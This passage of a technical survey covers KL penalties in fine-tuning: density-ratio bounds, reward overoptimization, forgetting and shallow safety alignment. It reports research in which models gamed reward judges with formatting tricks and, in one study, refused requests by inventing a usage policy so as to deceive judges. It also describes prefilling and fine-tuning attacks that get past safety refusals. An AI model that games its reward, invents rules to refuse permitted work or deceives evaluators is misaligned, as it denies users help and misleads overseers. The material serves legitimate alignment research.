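At β = 0.001 the cap is useless, because it only constrains harms with a reference probability around 10⁻⁴³⁴ or lower, and no harm worth worrying about is that rare. A tiny difference in reward can make a harm common. If all other outputs earn the same reward and the harm earns 0.01 more, its probability rises from one in a million to 2.2%. If it earns 0.02 more, its probability rises to 99.8%. A weight of 0.001 may still slow the model's drift from its reference, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, recommends it as the minimum for that purpose.

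A different cap can help when the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for all others. If the reference answers a prompt correctly with probability a, then Z is at least a·exp(1/β), so no density ratio exceeds 1/a, however small β is. An output can become at most five times as likely on a prompt that the reference solves 20% of the time, but up to a million times as likely on one that it solves once in a million tries. Therefore, q* could make a rare harm common only on hard prompts, for example if every reply that passes the check cheats.

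Neither cap applies when a learned reward has no maximum score. In the one-dimensional diffusion example, where the reward is the output itself, the density ratio is exp(√2·x − 1), which is 433 at x = 5 and keeps growing as x increases.

### Agents in unpredictable environments

In *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, Liu (2026) proves the cap for sequences of actions with certain results, such as a language model adding tokens to a reply. The cap fails for agents whose actions have random results, because fine-tuning changes which actions the agent chooses but not the probabilities of their results.

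This example simplifies one of Liu's constructions. An agent has up to 20 attempts at logging in to a service. Before each attempt, the reference gives up with probability ½. Each attempt succeeds half the time, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. Giving up earns 0. Failing 20 times in a row also earns 0 and locks a customer's account. The reference locks the account with probability (¼)²⁰, or 9×10⁻¹³. The optimal agent for β = 0.1 almost never gives up, because the next attempt may succeed, and it locks the account with probability 9×10⁻⁷.

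The harm has become about a million times more likely, even though it earns the lowest possible reward and the cap would be 22,026 if the consequences of actions were certain. The agent takes the risk because it can't choose which attempts succeed.

Liu proves a weaker limit for this setting. If each step has a reward between 0 and 1 and a task lasts H steps on average, an event with probability δ under the optimum has a reference probability of at least

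exp(−2.75·H/β)·δ^{1 + 6H/β}.

With H/β = 1, this allows the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to reach 21%, compared with 0.00027% under the cap. The constants are probably loose, but Liu shows that some power law of this kind is unavoidable when β is at least H.

### Why the optimum never removes a harm

The density ratio also has a lower bound, exp(−R/β), so finite rewards never eliminate an output that the reference can produce. If a harm makes up 1% of the reference's replies and receives a reward of 0 while everything else receives 1, its probability under q* is 0.37% at β = 1 and 4.6×10⁻⁷ at β = 0.1. A smaller β suppresses harms that the reward penalizes more strongly, but it also weakens the cap on harms that the reward happens to favor.

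Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, suggest a different target distribution for harms that should never happen. For a chatbot that must not curse, they set the reference probability of every reply with a curse word to 0, then rescale the other probabilities, which keeps their ratios the same. This is equivalent to giving cursing a reward of minus infinity, and its effectiveness depends on how accurately the test identifies curse words.

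### Fine-tuning as Bayesian updating

Korbak and colleagues propose this target as part of a Bayesian interpretation of KL regularization. In Bayesian statistics, one starts with a prior distribution, multiplies it by how well each possibility explains the evidence, and rescales to get a posterior. The formula for q* has the same form, with the reference as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence term and q* as the posterior.

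Suppose the reward is the log of the probability that a rater finds a reply inoffensive. At β = 1, q* is exactly the reference's distribution over replies, conditioned on the rater's approval. One could sample from it without training by generating replies from the reference and keeping each with its probability of approval. At β = 0.1, the approval probability is raised to the tenth power, as if ten independent raters had all approved, and at β = 0.001 it is as if a thousand had. But all these approvals come from one reward model, so their errors are not independent, and at small β a mistaken score counts as overwhelming evidence.

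Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian reading to explain why the penalty preserves fluency and variety. Maximizing the reward alone puts all probability on the highest-scoring outputs, even if the reward is perfect, while a posterior keeps some of its prior's spread, depending on β. Uehara and colleagues note that as β approaches zero, q* concentrates on the best output the reference can produce, and a language model can produce almost anything. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

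On their reading, fine-tuning can fail because developers chose a target that does not express what they want or because training missed the target.

### What survives imperfect training

As with diffusion samplers, missing the target costs β times the KL from the trained model to the optimum. If J(q) is the penalized objective, then

J(q*) − J(q) = β·KL(q||q*).

*PoEM* (2026) states this shortfall identity for language models, with the KL averaged over prompts. Liu proves it for agents in random environments, including agents whose choices depend on the whole history.

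A nearly optimal model is therefore close to q* in KL, but this only weakly limits the probability of rare events. The binary KL bound applies again, with q* in place of the reference. Suppose β = 0.1 and training ends 0.01 short of the best possible objective. The KL from q* is then 0.1 nats, and a harm with probability 10⁻⁶ under q* can have a probability of up to 1.2% in the trained model. At β = 0.001, the same shortfall allows 10 nats, and the harm's probability can reach 76%. The cap on density ratios that holds for q* need not hold for a nearly optimal model.

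To rule out even a tenfold rise in this harm at β = 0.1, developers would have to show that the model's penalized objective is less than 1.4×10⁻⁶ below its optimum. If rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3, they would need tens of billions of replies to measure the average reward that precisely, and they would also have to know the optimum's value. Training is unlikely to reveal such an error either, because it relies on sampled replies, which hardly ever contain a rare harm.

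Reaching q* may also be impractical. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) gives a lower bound on how many samples a learning algorithm must draw from the model to get close to the optimum. In the worst case, the number is at least on the order of the largest density ratio or exp(R/β), whichever is smaller. So the quantity that limits harm also measures how hard the optimum is to find. At β = 0.1, the algorithm could need about 22,000 samples. At β = 0.001, if the density ratios are anywhere near their cap, no training run will reach the optimum, and the result will depend on where the algorithm stops.

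### Resetting the reference

Experiments with reference resets, which periodically make the current model the new reference, show that the path of training matters too. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) introduced such resets because the KL term increasingly dominated the training loss and updates became very small. If every round reaches its optimum, each one multiplies the distribution by another factor of exp(r/β). After k rounds the result is proportional to

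p(x)·exp( k·r(x)/β ),

which is the optimum of a single run with weight β/k.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares the two on summaries of Reddit posts. A larger reward model stood in for human judgment as the true reward, and its ratings were used to train the proxy reward. One run of the language model Pythia 1B used β = 0.3 with a reset every 200 steps, and another used β = 0.06 without resets. The formula predicts the same optimum for both after five rounds. At step 1,200 the two runs had similar proxy rewards, as expected, but the run with resets had a clearly higher true reward. No fixed β that the researchers tried did as well.

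The formula for q* cannot explain the difference. The paper attributes it to long rounds settling in flat regions, where small changes to the network barely change the reward and the proxy is more accurate. Resets raised the share of summaries that beat the human-written reference from 62% to 78% for Pythia 1B, but made no real difference for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. On a separate instruction-following task, an ordinary KL penalty did better than resets for the largest model tested.

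*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that a method with resets can get close to the best achievable objective if each round ends close in KL to that round's optimum. Strong regularization helps by keeping the model near both the round's starting point and its target.

Resets also loosen the cap, which becomes exp(kR/β) after k rounds. With R = 1 and β = 0.3, an output can become at most 28 times more likely after one round, but up to 17 million times more likely after five. Developers log each round's KL from the latest reference, so the logged value can stay small throughout. *What Broke & Why* warns that resets weaken the anchor to the base model, and advises developers who rely on that anchor to keep the original reference and either raise β or stop earlier.

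## Does the penalty stop a model from exploiting errors in its reward?

In reward hacking, a model exploits errors in a proxy reward, so the proxy score keeps rising while the quality developers want stalls or falls. The KL penalty often reduces reward hacking in experiments, but a KL budget guarantees this only if the errors meet conditions that are hard to check.

### When the argument works

Write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. The argument for the penalty is that X is small where the reference puts most of its probability, so it stays small for any model close to the reference. One assumption makes this exact. If X averages zero under the reference and is sub-Gaussian with parameter s, the earlier bound on averages gives

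E_q[X] ≤ s·√(2κ)

for every model within the KL budget. A model's true gain is then at least its proxy gain minus s√(2κ). Suppose s = 0.5 and a model gains 2 units of proxy reward at a KL of 2 nats. The error accounts for at most 1 unit, so the true reward has risen by at least 1.

Training a proxy on rated examples usually supports only the weaker claim that its average squared error over the reference's outputs is small. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the proxy is exactly right except on one output in a million, where it gives 1 and the true reward is 0. The average squared error is only 10⁻⁶, and 100,000 rated examples would probably include none of the mistakes. But the proxy gives these outputs the highest possible score, and under the binary KL bound a model can produce them up to 9.5% of the time at 1 nat and 76% at 10 nats. The error's standard deviation is 0.001, while its sub-Gaussian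 parameter is about 0.19.

### True reward against KL

Human ratings are too expensive to track the true reward throughout training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters. They labeled 100,000 pairs of replies with it and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs. They then optimized GPT-3 models against these proxies, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.

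The true reward rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. With d = √KL and constants a and b that depend on the proxy and the method, the true gain followed

- d·(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling
- d·(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The best-of-n formula, chosen from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), remained accurate up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). On the fitted curves, the gain in true reward falls back to zero at four times the KL of the peak for best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Larger proxy reward models, and more data to train them on, gave higher true rewards.

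Most of these reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its weight β, the true reward still depended only on the KL the model had reached, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. At a given KL, penalized models had higher proxy rewards but no higher true rewards. They note that this result may be sensitive to training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty helps only when β makes training settle near the KL where the true reward peaks, and developers who cannot measure the true reward do not know where that is.

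They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling, so a KL that is safe for one method may not be safe for another. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that learn directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

The useful amount of KL also depends on how much preference data the proxy has seen. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a simplified model in which true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. A proxy learns from M comparisons, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that the true gain is at most

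σ·√( 2·min{ κ, ln(1 + 2pM) } ).

The reasoning is that M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about any others. With p = 1, the second limit is 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and 13.3 nats for 300,000. So 500 times as much data raises the largest possible gain by only 37%.

They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and much smaller models as proxies. A curve in √(ln M) fitted the peak true reward closely for the smallest proxy (R² = 0.992), but a curve in ln M fitted almost as well (0.990). They optimized against the proxies by selecting from or reweighting 8,192 stored replies per prompt, not by training language models, so the KL divergence could not exceed about 9 nats.

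### Does the penalty help diffusion models?

Uehara and colleagues tested their penalized method, ELEGANT, on DNA, proteins and images, but they measured the true reward only in the DNA experiment. The task there was to generate sequences of eight DNA letters that bind strongly to a human protein, and laboratory measurements gave the true score. They trained a proxy for this score on half the data and fine-tuned a diffusion model against it.

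| Method | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| ELEGANT without KL or a learned start | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Classifier guidance, no fine-tuning | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| ELEGANT, β = 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

ELEGANT reduced the gap between proxy and true reward from 0.24 to 0.11, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of the KL penalty, because ELEGANT also learns the starting distribution. Two other methods for limiting over-optimization, which update only some of the sampling steps, reached true rewards of 0.77 and 0.78. Even fine-tuning without a penalty greatly improved on the pretrained model, which scored about 0.45.

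The penalized models had not stayed very close to the reference either. In a run with β = 0.005, the paper reports a divergence of 82 for ELEGANT. The paper's definition of divergence omits the factor ½, so the path-space KL is roughly 41 nats. If the pretrained model generated the 65,536 possible sequences about equally often, a model that always produced the same sequence would have a KL over sequences of only about 11.1 nats. Most of the measured KL must then come from the intermediate steps or the continuous numbers that encode the letters, not from the choice of sequence.

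For proteins, ELEGANT reached a higher proxy reward than PPO (0.98 against 0.96), and its reported divergence was a third of PPO's. For images, the experimenters fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on an aesthetic score. Without a penalty, the score reached 8.80 and the reported divergence was 6.03. ELEGANT reached 8.62 with a divergence of 0.34. PPO reached only 5.98, with a divergence of 0.03, although its penalty weight was a thousand times smaller than ELEGANT's. PPO had learned little from the 12,800 reward evaluations each method received. The evidence that ELEGANT's images were better than the unpenalized model's comes from visual inspection, which showed that the unpenalized model stopped producing meaningful pictures after about ten epochs.

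He, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *GARDO* that a uniform penalty can be too weak or too strict. In a small example with several clusters of high-reward outputs, a weak penalty let the model collapse onto a few clusters, while a strong one stopped the reward from rising. In their view, this happens because the penalty treats all outputs alike, although only those with misleading scores need it, and because it holds the model near a reference that may rarely produce the best outputs.

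Their method, GARDO, applies the penalty to roughly the 10% of images whose scores look least trustworthy. It ranks each batch by the proxy and by two other reward models, and penalizes images that the proxy ranks much higher than the others do. It also resets the reference periodically and gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, which automatically tests whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right number, color and position. HPSv3 is a human preference model that was not used in training.

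| Model | GenEval (proxy) | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| Uniform penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO, β = 0.04 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

The uniform penalty completely prevented the loss of quality, but the model learned the task more slowly. With GARDO, the model learned as fast as it did without a penalty and kept most of the quality, although its HPSv3 score fell slightly below the starting point. He and colleagues also report gains on two other quality scores, but those come from the same reward models that select the images to penalize.

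A counting task supports the claim that the penalty can be too strict. After training on pictures of one to nine objects, a model with β = 0.04 drew ten objects correctly 9% of the time. The rate was 27% with β = 0.01, 28% without a penalty and 38% with GARDO.

The benefit of the penalty depends on the proxy. An object detector measures little of what makes a picture good, whereas PickScore, a model of human preferences, measures much more. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) compares models that Flow-GRPO trained on PickScore with and without KL. On a separate preference model, ImageReward, they scored 1.28 with the penalty and 1.24 without it, compared with 0.87 for the original model. However, different preference models may miss the same flaws. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) lists visual artifacts and oversaturated colors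 as typical signs of reward hacking in pictures.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail completely if the error X has a heavy tail, meaning one that falls more slowly than any exponential. Slightly raising the probability of extremely high scores can then increase the average proxy reward without limit while the KL divergence approaches zero, as in the earlier Pareto example.

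If the true reward V has a light tail, the gain in its average shrinks to zero as the KL divergence does. Suppose V is normal with standard deviation 1 and the error X is the earlier Pareto score. A model within 0.01 nats of the reference can then raise the average error to 190,000 or more, but it can raise the average of V by at most 0.14. The paper calls this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

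If the error X is instead light-tailed and independent of the true reward V, lowering β always raises the average true reward, and raises it without limit if V has no maximum. This is because exp(U/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), so with independence the tilted distribution changes V exactly as it would if the reward had no error. The tails must be light enough for the optimum to exist at every β, which holds for normal distributions but not for exponential ones. If V and X are both normal with standard deviation 1, the true gain is 1 at β = 1, with a KL of 1 nat, and 2 at β = 0.5, with a KL of 4 nats. In both cases, the true gain is half of the proxy gain.

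Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n sampling with normal and heavy-tailed errors in the reward. With a normal error, the true reward rose steadily up to n = 65,536. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it peaked, in most cases at n between 100 and 1,000 (a KL divergence of 3.6 to 5.9 nats), and then declined. With an extremely heavy-tailed error, it never rose noticeably.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

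The researchers tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, using 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by the chatbot Llama 2 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the chatbot's text both looked roughly normally distributed, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest that the errors in the reward are also light-tailed, though sampling reveals little about the rarest outputs.

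They therefore also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, using a method designed to find inputs that break chatbots' safeguards. The best sequence had a reward of 2.2377, but its log-probability under Llama 2 was −1,339.70. They calculate the cost of a model that produces this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama 2:

KL ≈ 0.01·( ln 0.01 + 1,339.70 ) = 13.35 nats.

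The printed formula has a sign error, but the KL of 13.35 is correct. The paper writes the reward gain as 0.01·(2.2377 − 0.3329), which is 0.019, but reports 0.0257. The reported figure matches a base reward of −0.3329, so a minus sign is probably missing. Either gain is tiny, since a model with the same KL could always return replies from the best-scoring one in 630,000.

This shows only that one particular string is a poor way to exploit Starling, not that every exploit incurs a large KL penalty. The string is about as improbable as random tokens, at 10 nats per token. A strategy such as flattering the user can be far more probable because it covers a vast number of fluent replies.

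### How much do the theorems matter for training?

Even with heavy-tailed errors, training might not find the models in the proof, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge are only one family of high-scoring models. With a fixed β, they expect both the KL and the proxy reward to grow, which could still improve the true reward. They worry more about training that holds the KL at a target, because a model can then keep raising the proxy reward by making the reward's errors more extreme, while lower quality reduces the proxy reward only slightly by comparison.

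They produced this failure deliberately by training Pythia 1B with PPO and a KL target of 0.5, after adding a heavy-tailed bonus to the reward that depended on how often a reply contained "the". Midway through training the replies were still reasonable, but later they consisted largely of "the", and the proxy reward exceeded one billion. This exploit was unusually easy to find, and they note that clipping the reward would have prevented it.

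The theorem does not apply to bounded rewards. But clipping a reward to bound it has a drawback when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. A trading agent with a clipped reward can receive the same reward for a huge loss as for a moderate one, so it has no incentive to prefer the moderate loss. Bounding the reward also does not rule out the worst cases of the binary KL bound, because a pass-or-fail reward is bounded and can still favor a rare kind of cheating.

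The reassuring theorem is on weaker ground, because errors and true rewards are probably not independent. Padding a reply, for example, can raise its score while making it worse. The paper gives an example in which the errors average zero at every level of true reward, so the proxy is unbiased. V is normal with standard deviation 1, and X is normal with standard deviation 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Extremely high proxy scores then come almost entirely from outputs with large errors and mediocre true rewards. As one selects for ever higher proxy scores, the average of V approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but outputs near V = 1 need the least error to pass a high threshold.)

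Dependence could also explain the peaks that Gao and colleagues measured, which cannot occur with independent, light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues favor this explanation, though they think OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

### Language models with and without the penalty

Recent experiments mostly involve bounded rewards, such as scores from a language model acting as a judge. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* trains Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics problems. The reward comes either from a rule that checks the answer and its format, or from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that is given the correct answer and grades each reply from 1 to 5. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

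| Reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

Without a penalty, models learned to fool the judge with unnecessary brackets and invented formatting tags. The KL penalty prevented the larger model from collapsing. This is among the clearest evidence in the penalty's favor, although the 1.5B results appear to come from single runs. With the rule-based reward, the penalty did not help, and it lowered the smaller model's score by eight percentage points. Gradient regularization did better in every comparison. It penalizes large gradients of the reward, which steers training away from narrow peaks in the score without limiting the model's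 distance from the reference.

Other experiments found no benefit from the penalty. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with a 120-billion-parameter model as the true judge. They trained chatbots against smaller judges that scored answers without reasoning first. The training score rose, but the true judge's score eventually fell. Penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 led to similar reward hacking, so they left the penalty out of their main runs.

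When the training judge reasoned before scoring, the chatbots learned to deceive both it and the true judge, whose rising scores made the problem seem solved. The chatbots refused the request, made up a usage policy that it supposedly violated, and then declared the refusal appropriate. This also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, where an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons. Measurements of "true" reward that rely on a larger model can therefore miss reward hacking entirely.

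The penalty can even preserve exploits that training would otherwise remove. The tilted distribution keeps equally rewarded replies in the same proportions as the reference, and this includes correct answers and exploits that pass the same check. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way*, unpenalized training reduced the share of exploits among passing answers by about ten percentage points. Raising β to 0.3 eliminated that reduction and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. In other settings in the paper, unpenalized training made exploits far more common, so keeping the reference's proportions would have been better.

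## Does a small KL mean that the model still behaves like the pretrained one?

A small KL does not by itself guarantee that a model keeps the reference's abilities, variety and safe behavior, even though developers expect it to. A model can drop an uncommon behavior with almost no increase in KL, and the KL limits only the average divergence over the training prompts. In experiments, models with a smaller KL often forget less, but the relationship is weaker than some textbooks suggest.

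### The cost of erasing a behavior

Suppose the reference adds a safety warning to a fraction π of its replies. If fine-tuning eliminates the warnings and keeps the proportions among all other replies, each remaining reply becomes 1/(1 − π) times as likely. The KL is the logarithm of that ratio:

−ln(1 − π).

No model without the warnings can have a smaller KL, because the binary KL bound gives the same value at δ = 0. Eliminating a behavior that appears in 1% of replies requires a KL of 0.01 nats, and eliminating one that appears in 10% requires 0.105 nats. Eliminating ten behaviors that each appear in 1% of replies, and never in the same reply, also requires 0.105 nats.

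A small KL preserves common behaviors better than rare ones. If the reference answers a type of question correctly 90% of the time, a fine-tuned model with a KL of at most 0.05 nats from the reference on those questions still answers at least 79% correctly. A model needs a KL of at least 4.6 nats to completely stop doing something that the reference does 99% of the time.

The same formula applies to diversity. An image generator that draws ten styles equally often can drop nine of them with a KL of 2.3 nats. In practice, the penalty can preserve much more diversity than this. In the GARDO experiments, a uniform penalty prevented almost all of the loss of diversity. That result depends on the reward and the training run, since a reward for a single style would have pushed the model toward dropping the others, which adds little KL.

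### Penalizing losses with KL(p||q)

The forward KL, KL(p||q), is infinite if a behavior's probability falls to zero, but it can be small even when the behavior becomes much rarer. The table gives the smallest possible KL in each direction when a behavior becomes a thousand times rarer.

| Frequency under the reference | KL(q\|\|p) | KL(p\|\|q) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.059 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.60 |
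| 50% | 0.69 | 3.1 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 6.8 |

A budget of 0.1 nats on KL(p||q) would protect the 10% behavior from such a cut, but not the 1% behavior.

For diffusion models with a fixed starting distribution, the path-space version is

KL(P||Q) = ½ E_P[ ∫ |u|²/σ² dt ].

The only change is that the average now runs over the reference's paths instead of the fine-tuned model's. In the one-dimensional example, one control removes all outputs above 1.28, the top 10%, with the smallest possible path KL. This control is about −0.2 at the start, but −8.3 on a path that has reached 2 at time 0.9. The fine-tuned sampler rarely reaches such points, so its path KL is only 0.105 nats. The reference reaches them often enough that KL(P||Q) is infinite.

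Developers can estimate KL(p||q) for a language model by scoring replies sampled from the reference. For a diffusion model with memoryless noise, they can add noise to pretraining images and compare the two networks' outputs on them. Data replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data, has a similar effect to penalizing KL(p||q), because the usual training loss on the old examples equals KL(data||model) plus a constant.

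Replaying old examples during fine-tuning protects only the behavior they cover. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) study developers who lack the original safety data and replay a substitute. They prove that the remaining loss on the original data is bounded by a term that shrinks as the replay weight grows, plus terms for the mismatch between the two datasets' prompts and answers, which more weight does not reduce. In a test on Llama-2-7B, the answers in the original data came from GPT-4. Replaying a second set of prompts preserved the original training better when GPT-4 had answered them than when an older model had. Replay can also interfere with the new task if the replayed data and the new data contain the same prompts but require different answers.

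Minimizing the usual direction, KL(q||p), can preserve old behavior. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) models a learner as a mixture of an old and a new component and minimizes the KL from the learner to a target that contains both. At the optimum, the old component has the same weight as in the target. If the components are far apart, learning the new one barely disturbs the old one. This result depends on the target containing the old behavior. The target of the penalized objective is q*, which may contain almost none of an old behavior that earns low reward.

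### An average over training prompts

Developers average the KL over training prompts, so the average can be small even when the KL on rare prompts is large enough to reverse a safe behavior. Suppose dangerous requests make up 0.1% of the prompts and the reference refuses 99% of them. A model that always complies has a KL of 4.6 nats on those prompts, which adds only 0.0046 nats to the average. If the training mix contains no dangerous requests, complying with them adds nothing. The same is true of image generators that take text prompts.

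If no prompt is more than w times as common in deployment as in training, the average KL in deployment is at most w times the average in training. If a prompt appears in deployment but never in training, w is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, apply this point to models that learn several tasks in turn. They prove that the average score on an old task changes by at most

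B·√(K/2),

where B is the range of possible scores and K is the KL of whole replies, averaged over the old task's prompts. They state the result for KL(old||new), but it follows from Pinsker's inequality, which works in both directions. The essential condition is that developers measure K on the old prompts. The KL on new prompts, which the usual penalty limits, does not appear in the bound.

The vision-language model Qwen3-VL-4B was trained on five tasks in sequence, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. The table gives average accuracy on each task just after training on it, and on all five tasks after training on the last one.

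| Method | Just after each task | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO, KL on current prompts | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% |

The penalty on current prompts improved final accuracy here, but not consistently across the three model sizes tested. CPO, the researchers' own method, tries to limit the KL on old prompts without storing those prompts. Near the old weights, this KL is approximately a sum of squared weight changes, each multiplied by how sensitive the old outputs are to that weight. To estimate sensitivity with little compute, CPO assumes that the weights that moved most during earlier tasks matter most, and it penalizes further changes to them. Protecting a random set of the same number of weights gave a final accuracy of only 56.2%, so the choice of weights matters. Because of the approximations,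 CPO does not guarantee any particular K, but the measured K per token was much lower with CPO than with GSPO.

### Changes in the first few tokens

The KL of a reply is a sum over its tokens, and a few tokens can account for most of it. Suppose the reference opens 99% of its replies to dangerous requests with a refusal and complies in the other 1%. A model that never opens with a refusal, but otherwise matches the reference, always complies. Its KL from the reference is 4.6 nats, all from the opening, which averages to 0.015 nats per token over a 300-token reply.

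Real chatbots resemble this example. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) measured the KL between the predictions of safety-trained models and those of the pretrained models they came from, at each token of the same harmful answers. The KL was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

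They also showed that whether a model answers harmfully depends heavily on these openings. The pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when they started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they started the safety-trained models' replies with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%. Fine-tuning can exploit the same weakness. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the KL from the original chatbot was again concentrated in the first tokens.

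Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers a mathematical explanation. Let h_t be the expected harm of a reply given its first t tokens. The gradient of the average harm is a sum over positions, and position t contributes

E[ Cov( h_t, ∇ ln q(x_t | x_{<t}) ) ],

where the covariance is over the choice of the next token. If every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero. Young calls the point after which this is always true the harm horizon. For example, if a reply that opens with "Sure, here is" always turns out harmful and one that opens with "I cannot" never does, harm gives no training signal for any later token.

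The same conclusion follows from the tilted distribution, without using gradients. If the reward depends only on the first k tokens, the factor exp(r/β) is the same for every continuation of those tokens, so q* continues them exactly as the reference does. If the reference is a pretrained model without safety training, q* keeps its harmful continuations.

This explanation is exact only if the opening fully determines whether the response is harmful. A model that sometimes starts to comply and then stops still receives some training signal at later tokens. Training on the opening can also change later tokens, because the network uses the same weights at every position. Young proposes rewarding recovery from harmful openings, which creates a training signal at every position. Qi and colleagues had already found that training on examples of such recoveries made models more robust.

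When a safety-trained chatbot is fine-tuned, a small KL at best preserves its existing behavior. If the chatbot's safeguards mostly affect the opening of its responses, users can get past that opening just as easily in a perfect copy.

### Does KL predict forgetting?

The strongest evidence that staying close to the pretrained model preserves its abilities comes from comparing many training runs. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved old abilities much better, even without a KL penalty.

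KL(p||q) on the new task's prompts was the best predictor of forgetting. The most detailed test used a small network that was first trained to recognize handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned only to tell odd digits from even ones. A quadratic curve in KL(p||q) explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing (R² = 0.96). The usual direction, KL(q||p), explained 93%, and measures of weight change explained at most 58%. For the language models, KL(p||q) explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

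Lambert's textbook gives 0.96 as a result across several kinds of training and recommends using the KL on new data to estimate forgetting. For language models, the relevant figure is the lower one, 0.71.

An experiment on the small network also gave evidence that a smaller KL causes less forgetting. Many ways of labeling the digits are fully correct, since any even digit counts as a correct label for a picture of an even digit. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which of these labelings was closest in KL to the original network and used it for supervised fine-tuning. That network forgot even less than those trained with reinforcement learning.

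"RL's Razor" attributes the advantage of reinforcement learning to its use of the model's own samples. If the reward is 1 for correct replies and 0 for others, keeping only the correct replies of the reference p gives the always-correct model q with the smallest KL(q||p). The paper proves that policy-gradient training converges to the closest such model when the set of distributions the model can represent is convex and some regularity conditions hold. Real networks do not satisfy the convexity condition in general, and the theorem uses KL(q||p), while the paper's best predictor of forgetting is KL(p||q).

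Later experiments confirm that reinforcement learning tends to forget less, but find a weaker link to KL. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion parameters on instruction-following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. They tested for forgetting on other tasks, including two safety benchmarks. The correlation between KL(p||q) and forgetting was 0.52, which corresponds to an R² of 0.27 for a straight line. Two of their Qwen 1.5B models show how misleading a single value can be:

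| New task | Training | KL(p\|\|q), nats | Average loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
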